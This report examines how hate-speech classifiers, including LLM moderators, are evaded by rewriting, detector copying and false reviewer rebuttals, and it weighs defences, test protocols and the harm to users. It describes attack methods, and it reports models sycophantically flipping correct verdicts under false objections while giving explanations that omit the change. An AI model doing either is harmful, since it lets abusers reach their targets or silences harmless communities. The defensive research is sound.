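| Paraphrase of the whole text | 82–94% | 35–44% | 29–42% |

Paraphrasing looks more effective than altering letters before people check the rewritten texts, but it ranks last afterward. For all three detectors, synonym swapping is more effective after this check if the program leaves group names unchanged, even though fewer texts get past the detector. Group names are among the words that most influence the detectors' scores, so an unrestricted program tends to replace them, and the text then no longer attacks the same people.

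### What the follow-up changed

Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated Shen and colleagues' experiments. On the same 120 texts, most of their success rates were within one percentage point of the originals. They also found a flaw in how Shen and colleagues had chosen the texts. For OpenAI's detector, Shen and colleagues included texts that scored above 0.055 but counted an attack as successful if the rewritten text scored below 0.37. Six of the 120 texts already scored below 0.37, so they counted as successes even if left unchanged.

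Attack success rates fell by about 6 points on average when measured on 120 fresh texts with consistent thresholds. Part of that drop may be chance, since the sample is small. The ranking of the attacks by success rate hardly changed.

OpenAI had meanwhile replaced its detector, and the new version was harder to fool by about 5 points on average. The largest improvement, 13 points, was against the synonym attack that leaves group names alone. That is encouraging because this attack best preserves the hateful meaning. But even the least effective method, altering letters, worked on 71% of the original texts and 67% of the fresh ones.

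Becker and colleagues also built a newer collection of texts, but used GPT-5-mini rather than people to label it. In a sample of 900 texts, the model's labels matched a human's 88% of the time. Its most common mistake was labeling harmless texts as hateful, so the results on this collection are less certain than those on the original.

Neither study tested implied hostility. Becker and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark of hostile arguments written to comply with platform rules. Many systems that catch explicit hate fail on this benchmark.

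### Attacks on a copy

The synonym attack needed between 207 and 329 queries per text, enough for a platform to notice. Shen and colleagues therefore also copied the detectors. They sent each detector about 5,800 texts, recorded its answers and trained a small model to reproduce them. The copies agreed with the originals on 93% to 96% of other texts.

Posts prepared on a copy of a detector nearly always fooled the copy, but they fooled the real detector only 21% to 50% of the time. Using a copy was 13 times faster for Perspective and 21 times faster for OpenAI's service, mainly because it avoided waiting for their replies. It saved no time against TweetHate, which the researchers ran on their own computer. A less faithful copy, trained on only 100 of TweetHate's answers, still produced posts that fooled TweetHate 23% of the time, compared with 50% for a copy trained on the full set.

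The platform is most likely to notice someone trying to copy its classifier while the attacker is collecting the classifier's answers. Shen and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns of queries then, but they did not test whether this works, and a group could spread the queries over many accounts.

### Training on attacked texts

Adversarial training adds altered texts with their correct labels to the training data. In *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024) tried it on three toxicity classifiers. One was trained on about 20,000 tweets, and two were trained on 1.48 million comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The attack changed letters and replaced words with synonyms until the classifier labeled a toxic text as harmless.

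| Classifier | Training | Attack success | F1 on ordinary texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | Ordinary | 72% | 0.730 |
| Tweets | Plus texts from the same attack | 11% | 0.738 |
| Tweets | Plus texts from five other attacks | 6% | 0.685 |
| Comments, toxic or not | Ordinary | 99% | 0.823 |
| Comments, toxic or not | Plus texts from the same attack | 60% | 0.823 |
| Comments, by kind of toxicity | Ordinary | 99% | 0.587 |
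| Comments, by kind of toxicity | Plus texts from the same attack | 72% | 0.594 |

Bespalov and colleagues tested the defence against an attacker that adapts in a limited way. They reran the attack against each retrained classifier, so the program could respond to the new scores. But it could choose only from a fixed list of substitutions, most of which also appeared in the training texts. The five other attacks used similar substitutions. An LLM that changes its whole approach after a failure is a stronger attacker, and the study didn't include one.

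The benefit was also uneven, as the attack almost stopped working on tweets but still succeeded more than half the time on comments. The most robust tweet classifier lost 4.5 points of F1 on ordinary texts, and its average recall across the three classes fell from 0.71 to 0.64.

Nobody checked systematically whether the altered texts were still toxic, and in some of the published examples the insult has disappeared. Training a classifier to call such texts toxic means training it on wrong labels. The attack also altered only toxic texts, so a classifier trained on them may learn to treat odd spelling itself as a sign of toxicity and flag harmless posts by people who write in dialect or type carelessly. Adding harmless posts altered in the same ways to the training data should reduce that risk.

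A team with only a few dozen examples can generate altered copies of them with almost no effort, but Bespalov and colleagues did not test training sets that small. For a classifier that learns from its prompt, the equivalent is to add attacked examples with correct labels to the prompt. This worked well in *ICL-Evader* but also reduced accuracy on ordinary posts somewhat.

### Random synonyms

A simpler remedy is to replace words at random, without trying to fool the classifier. In *Few-shot Hate Speech Detection Based on the MindSpore Framework*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025) swapped 10% of the words in their training texts for dictionary synonyms. On HateXplain, F1 was 65.6% with the swaps and 62.6% without them.

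This is evidence only about ordinary accuracy. Qin and colleagues call the method adversarial and describe the model as more robust, but they didn't test it against a fixed set of attacks or an adaptive one. It's also doubtful that the result applies to few-shot classifiers. The paper doesn't give the number of training examples, and the researchers tried to imitate a shortage of data by merging the training and validation sets, which makes the training set larger. Their model also learned its vocabulary from the task's own texts, while a few-shot classifier starts from a pretrained language model that has already learned many synonyms and may gain less from training on more of them.

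### New terms in the prompt

When a community adopts new insults, a team can add them to the prompt without retraining the model. *Moderating New Waves of Online Hate with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Vishwamitra, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduces HateGuard, which automates this step. HateGuard uses an LLM that reasons step by step about whether a post is hateful, and it adds new derogatory terms and targets from recent posts to the prompt.

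HateGuard's developers tested it on tweets about the COVID-19 pandemic, the 2021 attack on the US Capitol and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Of 4,000 labelled tweets, 1,647 were hateful. HateGuard's accuracy was between 10.59% and 88% higher than that of the existing models they compared it with. It is also faster than the conventional cycle of collecting, labelling and training, which they estimate takes about six months.

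Their threat model does not include users who try to deceive moderation tools, so the gains apply to language that changes with events. A group that wants to evade the classifier can drop a term as soon as posts containing it start to disappear. The defence then depends on how quickly the team notices the replacement. Attackers can also exploit automatic updates. The organisers of Operation Google wanted software to learn to treat the company's name as a slur, and a system that adds terms automatically might do so. A person should therefore approve each new term, and the prompt should include a harmless post that uses the term in its ordinary sense.

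### More labelled posts of the usual kind

Jian and colleagues also tested whether ordinary safety training protects small models. They fine-tuned three of them on 5,000 real posts from a moderation platform, half harmful and half harmless, covering the same five categories as the attacks. Then they reran all twelve rounds against each fine-tuned model, so the attacker could adapt fully to the defence.

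| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 92.2% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 90.6% | 92.5% |

On abuse, the largest improvement was a drop from 98.3% to 94.4%, for Qwen3-4B. Training on labelled posts evidently did little to improve how the models handled rewrites that were not in the training data.

This is consistent with the results of adversarial training, because Bespalov and colleagues trained on the output of attacks, while Jian and colleagues trained on normal moderation data and tested against a far more flexible attacker. Training a classifier on an LLM's rewrites and then letting the LLM attack again would settle the matter. A team should not assume that the large improvement on tweets would carry over until it has run this experiment on its own system.

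### A test protocol

The procedure below suits a team with a few weeks and a modest budget.

1. Describe the attacker. The threat model already states what the attacker can see. The test plan adds how many attempts each post gets, and who or what does the rewriting. The team should run the test once with outcomes only and once with scores, since an attacker with a copy has scores. Twenty attempts per post is a reasonable start, because an LLM made most of its progress in the first few of twelve rounds.

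2. Freeze the system. The test should use the deployed version with its prompt, examples, filters and threshold. The same threshold has to decide which posts enter the test and which rewrites count as successes, or the team will repeat the error that Becker and colleagues found.

3. Draw the posts. A workable sample is 200 hateful and 200 harmless posts from the held-out data, spread over the groups that users attack and the dialects they write in. A rate measured on 200 posts is uncertain by up to 7 points either way. If no attack succeeds on any of the 200, the true rate could still be 1.5%, which is enough for a persistent group.

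4. Run all three levels of test. For the adaptive one, the team needs a strong rewriting model that carries out the task, and people who know the slang of the communities concerned. It should record refusals separately, since they say nothing about the classifier. The rewrites are dangerous material, so access should be restricted. Shen and colleagues, for example, release their data and code only to applicants they have reviewed.

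5. Have people judge the successes. Three readers, at least one of them from the community in question, see the rewrite without the original and write down what it means. The attack counts if two of the three recognise the same target and the same hostility.

6. Alter the harmless posts in the same ways and count how many the classifier flags. Raising the catch rate is easy if nobody looks at these. When Becker and colleagues chose thresholds for the best overall F1, Perspective correctly flagged 87 texts in the category for gay people and wrongly flagged 508. Many of the mistakes contained the word "gay" and nothing hostile. The problem did not appear with the original thresholds.

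7. Attack again after every repair. The new attack starts from scratch against the repaired classifier and includes a class of rewriting that the repair did not use. Replaying the old successes is a cheap extra check, but they have become a fixed set.

### What to report

The results in this table are invented, to show the form of a useful report.

| Measure | Example result |
|---|---|
| Hateful posts missed as written | 30 of 200 (15%) |
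| Posts missed in a fixed adversarial set | 52 of 200 (26%) |
| Caught posts that got through after up to 20 attempts | 90 of 170 (53%) |
| The same, counting only rewrites that readers still found hateful | 72 of 170 (42%) |
| Success after 1, 5 and 20 attempts, with the same reader check | 9%, 28%, 42% |
| Harmless posts flagged as written | 4 of 200 (2%) |
| Harmless posts flagged after similar alterations | 14 of 200 (7%) |
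| Highest and lowest valid success rate by targeted group | 58%, 31% |

The report should state the denominator of every percentage. In the example, attackers succeed on 72 of the 170 posts the classifier had caught, or 42%. If they start with all 200 hateful posts, 30 get through unchanged and another 72 after rewriting, so 102 of 200, or 51%, end up on the platform. Shen and colleagues use the first kind of figure and Jian and colleagues use the second, which is one reason not to compare their headline numbers directly.

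The person who approves the system also needs the description of the attacker, the versions of the classifier and the rewriting model, and the date.

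## Protecting reports and reviewer feedback from manipulation

A classifier that is robust to rewritten posts may still change a correct answer when somebody objects to it. Many moderation systems reconsider a decision after a user report, a reviewer's note or an appeal. If the objection goes to a large language model along with the post, the person who wrote the objection can influence the new decision without changing the post.

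Systems that take comments seem to be spreading, and people can argue with them in a way they can't with a classifier that only scores each post once. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that users Meta has banned by mistake can often appeal only to more AI.

Objections can make a harmless post look hateful or a hateful post look harmless. A reviewer might insist that the joke "Only our goalkeeper could lose his keys in an empty room" mocks people with memory loss, or describe a hateful post as banter, a quotation or in-group humour. A platform needs to measure these two kinds of manipulation separately, because some defences reduce one and increase the other.

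### Judge, object, judge again

Lu and colleagues, whose study appeared in August 2026, tested both directions with what they call a rejudge protocol. A model first reads a definition of hate speech and a post, and answers "hateful" or "normal". It then receives the same definition and post, along with its earlier answer and a message attributed to a trained human annotator, and answers again. The message always argues for the wrong label.

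The false messages, or rebuttals, come in four types:

- A **direct** rebuttal only states the opposite label.
- A **rationale** rebuttal adds an explanation of why this particular post deserves that label.
- A **boundary** rebuttal adds a general rule that makes the definition of hate speech narrower or broader.
- A **boundary and rationale** rebuttal contains both the rule and the explanation.

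Linguists wrote the rules. GPT-5.1 drafted the explanations, and people checked that they were relevant and plausible.

The posts came from two English datasets. SBIC has 44,671 posts involving stereotypes and social biases, and IHC has 19,133 posts, in which much of the hate is implied. The accuracies give hateful and normal posts equal weight, so random guessing would score 50%. The table shows the results on SBIC.

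| Model | Before any rebuttal | After a direct rebuttal | After the strongest rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 83.9% | 80.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 84.8% | 64.7% | 43.7% |
| Claude-4.5 | 85.6% | 41.8% | 37.6% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 78.3% | 74.2% | 45.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.9% | 52.2% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.0% | 24.2% | 4.2% |

For every model except Gemini-2.5, the strongest rebuttal combined a rule with an explanation. Gemini-2.5 did worst when it received the rule alone. A model that always adopted the reviewer's label would score zero, so scores far below 50% mean that a model is adopting that label. GPT-5.1 lost about a quarter of its accuracy, and Qwen3-8B lost about 70%.

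Ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to these losses. Claude-4.5 had the best initial score in the table, but a contradiction with no argument cut it by more than half. Larger models were not safer either. Among three versions of Qwen3.5, ordinary accuracy on SBIC rose with size from 64.8% to 78.8%, but accuracy after the combined rebuttal fell from 42.6% to 19.6%. The smallest version looked robust only because it labeled almost everything hateful, and it labeled just 5% of normal posts correctly after the rebuttal.

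### Harmless posts were usually easier to flip

On IHC, the combined rebuttal reduced the four main models' accuracy by a relative average of 69.7% on normal posts and 23.1% on hateful posts. In absolute terms, average accuracy fell from 62.5% to 21.5% on normal posts and from 82.0% to 62.0% on hateful posts, so the loss on normal posts was about twice as large. Qwen3-8B inflates the relative figure for normal posts because it classified only 36% of them correctly before the rebuttal.

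Llama-3.1-8B had the opposite bias. After a direct rebuttal on SBIC, it correctly classified 13% of hateful posts and 36% of normal ones. Stronger rebuttals flipped nearly all its judgments in both directions.

Lu and colleagues describe these leanings as stable for most models, but GPT-5.1 is an exception. The combined rebuttal reduced its accuracy more on normal posts than on hateful ones in IHC, but did the opposite in SBIC. A team therefore can't guard only against the weakness listed for its model in a published table. It has to test both directions on its own posts.

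### Lost confidence and repeated objections

Some judgments stay correct after a rebuttal but become less certain. To measure this, the researchers recorded the probability that two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-E4B, assigned to the correct label before and after each rebuttal. They counted a judgment as "drifted" if it stayed correct but this probability changed by more than 0.15.

| Attempt on SBIC | Flipped | Drifted | Stable |
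|---|---|---|---|
| Whitewashing | 20.5% | 5.2% | 74.3% |
| Smearing | 57.0% | 4.8% | 38.2% |

Drift is much less common than flipping, but it affects about one in nine of the normal posts that keep their label after smearing. It matters most when a platform acts on scores. Suppose the goalkeeper joke has a hate score of 0.30 and a false objection raises it to 0.48. The label is still "normal", so a log of labels shows no change. But if the platform reduces the reach of anything above 0.45, fewer people see the joke.

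When the researchers added a second objection, following a rule with an explanation or an explanation with a rule, accuracy fell by a further 18.3% on average for GPT-5.1 and 30.2% for Qwen3-8B. The drop was larger for GPT-5.1 when the explanation came first, and for Qwen3-8B when the rule came first.

A neutral follow-up message that only asked the models to reconsider reduced accuracy further, by 9% to 14% for GPT-5.1 and by up to 5.5% for Qwen3-8B. The false rebuttal was still in the conversation when the models reconsidered, and the request itself may have suggested that their latest answer was wrong.

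### Honest corrections work too

Reviewer comments can also help the model, so a platform that stopped showing them to it would lose that benefit. When Lu and colleagues ran the protocol with rebuttals that argued for the correct label, the combined form raised Qwen3-8B from 75.9% to 97.3% and Gemma4-E4B from 78.3% to 95.2% on SBIC.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much false feedback a system can tolerate before it would do better without any. If a share *f* of comments is false and the rest are honest, the break-even point is

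$$f=\frac{\text{accuracy with honest feedback}-\text{accuracy with none}}{\text{accuracy with honest feedback}-\text{accuracy with false feedback}}$$

For Qwen3-8B this gives (97.25 − 75.87) / (97.25 − 22.25), or about 29%, and for Gemma4-E4B about 34%. The real limit is probably lower, because the calculation assumes that honest reviewers are never mistaken. Feedback can also improve overall accuracy while harming one community. If only 2% of comments are false but all of them concern that community's posts, much of what it writes is removed even though average accuracy rises.

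Platforms have good reason to keep considering users' objections. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That is about 50 million reversals, though the original decisions may not all have been errors, and not all involved hate speech.

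### Warnings, a second reviewer and retraining

Lu and colleagues tried two warnings on Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-E4B after the models had changed their answers. The first told the model to recheck its label and ignore any instructions hidden in the reviewer's message. The second told it to set the reviewer's opinion aside and judge only from the post and the definition. On SBIC, the second warning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 22.3% to 44.3%, still far below the original 75.9%. Gemma4-E4B gained only about two points. The recovery came almost entirely on normal posts, so the warnings did little against whitewashing. Lu and colleagues also credit "explicit reasoning prompts" in their abstract, but they report no separate test of them.

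Research on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, suggests that the form of the warning matters. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) finds that telling a model to disregard the user's assumption can make that assumption more influential. Prompting the model to work through the question under both the assumption and its opposite was much more effective, and in one setting cut a Llama model's sycophancy score from 0.97 to 0.07. The same prompt made a Gemma model worse in another setting, and the questions were not about hate speech, so a moderation team would need to test the prompt before using it.

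The third defence placed a second reviewer's message, arguing for the correct label, ahead of the false one. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on SBIC rose to 53.7%, the highest of the three defences, but the model was right about 99.8% of hateful posts and only 7.6% of normal ones. It almost always answered "hateful" when the two reviewers disagreed, and Gemma4-E4B did nearly the same. An attacker could therefore get a normal post labelled hateful by creating a disagreement about it. The defence as tested also needed the correct label, which a live system wouldn't have.

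Retraining worked far better. The researchers fine-tuned three small models on examples of the rejudging task, then repeated the combined attack on SBIC.

| Model | Original: before and after attack | Fine-tuned: before and after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76.0% → 22.3% | 87.6% → 84.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.8% → 4.2% | 87.3% → 86.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 73.5% → 32.9% | 87.6% → 85.9% |

The small remaining loss fell mainly on normal posts. It is less clear that the models learned to tell good objections from bad ones, because the published results don't include honest corrections after fine-tuning, and a model that had learned to ignore reviewers altogether would score about the same. If the models do ignore reviewers, a platform could get the same protection more simply by keeping the comments out of the prompt. The researchers also didn't let an attacker adapt to the retrained models.

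### From the laboratory to a platform

Every post in the main experiments received a false rebuttal, so the results measure the damage per false objection. They do not measure how often real reviewers are hostile or how much damage ordinary user reports do. The rebuttals were presented as coming from a "trained human annotator", while a report may be only a category chosen from a menu. A platform that uses reports only to decide which posts to check never shows the model an argument. If it also passes on reporters' comments, an attacker could try something close to the experiment, though models might give less weight to an anonymous user.

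The boundary rebuttals also raise the question of who may change the policy. Platforms change their rules, and a model should follow a new rule when it comes from the policy team. Here the rule came from a reviewer and conflicted with the definition in the same prompt, which covered both explicit and implicit hostility. A deployed system should state who may change the policy and keep rules proposed by anyone else out of the prompt. The exact percentages may not carry over, because the models had to answer in one word and most of them now have newer versions.

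### Coordinated false reports

Meta defines mass reporting as a coordinated effort to abuse its reporting systems "to get accounts or content incorrectly taken down". There is little recent public evidence about it. Meta organised its August 2026 threat report around five areas, including fraud, terrorism and influence operations, but mass reporting is not one of them.

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would rely more on reports before acting on less severe violations, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). This should spare many harmless posts from automatic removal, but it also gives people who file reports more influence over which posts the platform examines.

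In Albania, protesters against a luxury coastal development lost posts and whole accounts in the summer of 2026. The campaign group Repro Uncensored documents dozens of cases in *Coordinated Digital Attacks Target Activists Documenting Albania’s Flamingo Revolution*. It says one person who filed reports admitted receiving $1,800 in cryptocurrency to take down several accounts. Most cases seem to have involved copyright claims, which platforms handle differently from hate speech reports.

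Meta restored some of the Albanian accounts and acknowledged that it had removed them by mistake, according to SafeJournalists Network's *Social media platforms must protect media and public-interest accounts from coordinated manipulation*. In the same statement, the network says that bots and malicious reports had contributed to suspensions of independent media in Serbia. It also says that nobody has verified who was behind the Albanian incidents or whether they all worked the same way.

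The clearest case involving hate speech dates from 2022, when Meta removed about 200 accounts operated from Russia that had reported other users for invented violations, including hate speech and bullying, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Fake ukrainian surrender messages meta threat report*. None of these cases establishes that a false report changed an LLM's judgment.

Even sincere reports are an unrepresentative sample. *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025) finds that users' group loyalties affect what they report. It also cites a 2023 survey in which only 20% of UK internet users had reported the last harmful content they came across. When so few people report, a small organised group can easily outnumber the sincere reporters.

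### Reports should open a review and then drop out

The first safeguard is to use reports to select posts for review, but not to determine the outcome. The reviewer, whether a person or a model, receives the post and its context, but not the number of reports or the reporters' conclusions.

Counting reports as evidence can let a coordinated group get a post removed. Suppose a classifier gives the goalkeeper joke a hate score of 0.05, and the platform multiplies the odds of "hateful" by 1.1 for each report. One report barely changes the score, but sixty multiply the odds by about 304 and raise the score to 0.94, enough for automatic removal at a threshold of 0.9. This calculation assumes the sixty reports are independent, but they may all come from one group chat.

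Reviewing a post repeatedly is risky even if the reports don't influence any single review. If a review has a 2% chance of wrongly removing a harmless post, fifty independent reviews give a 64% chance that at least one does. Once a person has cleared a post, further reports should reopen the case only if they contain new facts, such as evidence that a phrase has become a code for a group. Someone should check those facts against other sources before they affect the decision.

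### Checking who gives feedback

Reviewers need personal logins with two-step authentication, and the platform should tie every comment to a login so that nobody can pose as a trained annotator by claiming to be one in a report. Staff can check reviewers' accuracy by mixing posts with known answers into their normal work. They should break down the results by type of error (wrongly flagging or wrongly clearing a post) and by the group concerned, because an overall score can hide bias. A reviewer who handles 1,000 posts and deliberately misjudges all 40 that concern one religious group is still right 96% of the time if the other decisions are correct. Checks should continue however long a reviewer's history is, since a patient attacker can build up a good record before starting to misjudge posts.

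In the EU, the Digital Services Act already gives priority to notices from vetted organisations called trusted flaggers. *There is literally zero funding* (2026) finds that the scheme faces practical obstacles and that its transparency records are too incomplete to evaluate the flaggers' work or the platforms' responses. Trusted flaggers' work therefore still needs to be checked after they are approved.

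*Victim-Centred Abuse Investigations and Defenses for Social Media Platforms* (2025) proposes having other users help verify reports and allowing platforms to charge reporters a fee to discourage abuse of the system. A fee would probably deter some real victims too, but it would hardly affect a group that can pay $1,800 for removals. Limiting how many reports each account can file seems fairer.

### A second judgment without the first

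Whoever reconsiders a decision should see neither the first answer nor the objection. Lu and colleagues did not test a fully blind second judgment, but their results support using one rather than a warning, because most of the damage remained even after an explicit instruction to ignore the reviewer.

Kim and Khashabi (2025) provide indirect support in *Challenging the Evaluator*. They found that models endorse a counterargument more readily when a user raises it as a follow-up than when the models compare both positions at once. Detailed reasoning made a wrong objection more persuasive, and casual feedback swayed models more than formal criticism did. Showing both positions together may not solve the problem, because when Lu and colleagues gave models two conflicting reviews of the same post, the models nearly always chose "hateful". It is safer to leave the arguments out of the prompt and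 have a person weigh them.

A blind review also needs a different judge, because the same model given the same prompt with its randomness switched off should repeat its first answer, including any mistakes. The second judgment should come from another model, a differently worded prompt or, for serious cases, a person. When the two judgments disagree, a person decides from the post and its context alone, then decides again after reading the objection.

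### Auditing changes in both directions

The platform should log each post's label and score before and after feedback, and count changes to "normal" separately from changes to "hateful". If attackers get 50 hateful posts relabelled as normal and 50 normal posts relabelled as hateful in the same week, the total number of posts labelled hateful stays the same, and a chart of removals shows nothing unusual.

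A monthly audit might draw 100 label changes in each direction and give them to people who can't see which way the label moved. They should also check some unchanged decisions, because a system that rejects every correction is faulty too. Auditors shouldn't rely on the model's explanations. When Qwen3-8B explained its decisions after a boundary rebuttal, up to a third of its explanations on IHC cited evidence in the post without mentioning that the judgment had changed.

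The European Commission says online platforms must publish how many users they suspend for misusing their services. A platform that also tracked how many false reports preceded each suspension would learn how quickly it catches abuse of its reporting tools.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

| Safeguard | Status | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the rejudging task | Tested on three small models; strong protection | No published test of honest corrections afterwards |
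| Warning the model about the reviewer | Tested on two small models; partial recovery | Little help against whitewashing |
| Adding an opposing reviewer | Tested on two small models | Most normal posts end up labelled hateful |
| Reports open a review but don't count as evidence | Reasoned proposal | May discard useful context unless staff check new facts |
| Checking identity and track record | Reasoned proposal | Attackers can build a good record first |
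| Blind second judgment by a different judge | Reasoned proposal with indirect support | Costs a second decision |
| Auditing changes in both directions | Reasoned proposal | Finds damage only after it has happened |

A team can run the rejudge protocol on its own system before launch. The team needs 100 hateful and 100 harmless posts that the classifier judges correctly, each paired with a false objection, and as many misjudged posts as it can find, each paired with an honest objection. It should submit the objections through the real report form or reviewer tool, so that the test includes any filtering the platform applies. The test produces four percentages: how often false objections change a hateful verdict to harmless, how often they change a harmless verdict to hateful, and how often honest objections correct errors in each direction. The team should repeat the test whenever it changes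 the model, the prompt or the way feedback reaches the model.

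## What users experience when the classifier is manipulated

A classifier error affects the target of an abusive post that stays up or the author of a harmless post that comes down, as well as bystanders whose feeds change. These errors also hurt people when nobody has manipulated the classifier, but an attacker can choose which people they hurt.

### A million posts

In an invented example, a platform receives 1,000,000 posts in a week, 10,000 of them hateful, and removes every post its classifier flags. The classifier's recall is 90%, so it catches 9,000 hateful posts and misses 1,000. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 990,000 harmless posts, or 9,900.

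Now suppose an organised group wrote 2,000 of the 10,000 hateful posts and disguised them well enough that 60% get through, close to the average success rate for abuse in *EvoHarmBench*. The classifier misses 1,200 of the group's posts and, as before, 10% of the other 8,000. That makes 2,000 misses, twice as many as before, while recall falls only from 90% to 80%. If the group aimed its posts at 100 people, 20 posts each, each person now faces an average of 12 abusive posts instead of 2.

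The group also targets all 5,000 posts that a small community wrote that week, which are harmless, and gets 1,000 of them flagged. The classifier would have flagged 50 of the 5,000 anyway, so the number of flagged posts across the platform rises by 950, or about 10%, while the community loses a fifth of its posts for the week.

| Measure | Ordinary week | Week with both campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all posts | 98.9% | 98.7% |
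| Hateful posts missed | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of the group's 2,000 hateful posts that stay up | 10% | 60% |
| Harmless posts wrongly flagged | 9,900 | 10,850 |
| Share of all harmless posts wrongly flagged | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Share of the smeared community's posts wrongly flagged | 1% | 20% |

Accuracy and the overall rate of wrongful flags would barely change that week, because neither campaign touched most of the posts. The team can see the harm only when it calculates error rates for the people under attack.

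### The person under attack

A case before Meta's Oversight Board gives some idea of what people have to do to stop persistent abuse. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, Board member McConnell describes an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that repeatedly threatened and degraded a female journalist. Meta removed the posts and gave the account "strikes", or penalty points for violations, but permanently disabled it only after the journalist had contacted Meta's staff. McConnell adds that such abuse is often linked to physical violence, and that there is evidence it drives women out of journalism and public life.

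Meta had recognised those posts as violations, but if a disguise works, the target also has to convince somebody that the post is abusive. CyberWell, a nonprofit that monitors online antisemitism, told the Oversight Board in October 2026 that coded words, jokes and disclaimers can make hateful posts look harmless to anyone without the context. The target usually has that context, but a reporting form that offers only a menu of categories gives them nowhere to explain it.

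Targets can also see more abuse without anyone fooling a classifier. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. In *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, Hutchinson (2026) attributes the rise to Meta's looser rules. Removals of posts for hateful conduct had already fallen from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million in the first quarter of 2025, according to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. The drop presumably reflects both fewer mistaken removals and more abuse left up. People who read the abuse can't tell whether it got through because of a policy, a weak classifier or wording designed to evade detection.

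### The person who loses a post or an account

A single wrongful removal may only annoy a user, but platforms often count removals against the account. Suppose the smeared community in the example has 500 members who wrote ten posts each, and the platform suspends anyone with three removals. If each post's removal is independent of the others, a member's chance of suspension is about 1 in 9,000 in an ordinary week, when the removal rate is 1%, and about 1 in 3 when the rate is 20%. The twentyfold rise in removals therefore increases suspensions almost three-thousandfold. A real campaign would probably concentrate on a few prominent members, who would then be nearly certain to lose their accounts.

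McConnell points out that people can depend on an account for their livelihood and keep a photo library and years of messages in it. Losing one account can also mean losing others linked to it. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) describes how Fran Soza Martínez, a Nicaraguan journalist in Berlin, found in May 2026 that Instagram had blocked two accounts, one for a podcast on queer and migrant topics and one for an equipment rental for queer and trans artists. Meta had taken down the Facebook account linked to both. Its email gave no specific reason, and the appeal link led to a notice that Meta was already reviewing documents, though Soza Martínez had not submitted any.

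PRAZZLE Arts, an artists' platform run from Hamburg, lost its Instagram page in a similar way. Its founder, Ann Austin, paid for Meta's verified subscriptions because Meta promises subscribers access to human support. She reached a person once but got no help, and Meta later permanently disabled the account. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give a clear and specific reason for a suspension. Meta says it does this, but the users in these cases dispute that.

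Both stories are relevant because a victim of smearing would go through the same appeals process, though neither involves a proven attack or a known hate speech decision. Someone who doesn't know which post caused the ban can't show that a false report led to it.

### Everyone else

Both kinds of error affect bystanders less. In the invented example, hateful posts make up about 0.1% of the posts left online in an ordinary week and 0.2% during the campaigns. A person who reads 100 random posts a day would see a hateful one every five days during the campaigns instead of every ten. Real feeds aren't random, so followers of the people under attack would see far more.

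The missing posts are harder to notice. A reader who no longer sees posts from the smeared community cannot tell whether its members stopped writing or the platform removed their posts. People may also draw conclusions about those whose posts disappear. According to Austin, after PRAZZLE Arts disappeared from Instagram, festivals that had worked with it began to question its stability, and some stopped replying. There is much less evidence about how manipulation affects bystanders' trust in a platform, and a general rise in distrust could have many other causes.

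### Who already bears more of the errors

Toxicity classifiers treat users unequally even before an attack. Researchers have raised this concern since at least 2018, when some proposed artificial test sets for finding classifiers that treat a group's name as a sign of toxicity. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) traces the later research. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Annotators labelled fewer of these tweets offensive when told the likely dialect, so part of the bias came from the labels. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found a similar bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

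The problem persists in later models. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier, and found that its average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for African American English as for standard American English, and its average "identity hate" score was 8.8 times as high. These ratios don't show how many more posts a platform would remove. A platform that removes posts scoring above 0.9 would keep a post scoring 0.09 as well as one scoring 0.01. Ghimire considers the seemingly neutral threshold the greater harm because it turns biased scores into biased decisions.

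Reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted community use among themselves with pride or affection, are harder still. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 people from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities to judge 300 texts containing one of three slurs. Members of the same community often disagreed, with agreement scores between 0.06 and 0.21, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. For two of the three slurs, Perspective's scores matched the annotators' judgments better when the annotators imagined an outsider as the author. The annotators came from professional networks in AI, so they don't represent their communities, but a team that asks one community member for the "correct" label should expect another to give a different one.

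Replacing Perspective with an LLM doesn't solve this. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, November 2026) audited four moderation systems and four general-purpose models on the same texts. None reliably agreed with the community's judgment, and all did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities. Only the systems that receive their policy in the prompt could be steered, and adding explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use changed their explanations more than their decisions. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, which are well behind those in use now, and disagreement among the annotators limits how well any system could score. Still, the result suggests that adding more policy text to the prompt may not fix the problem.

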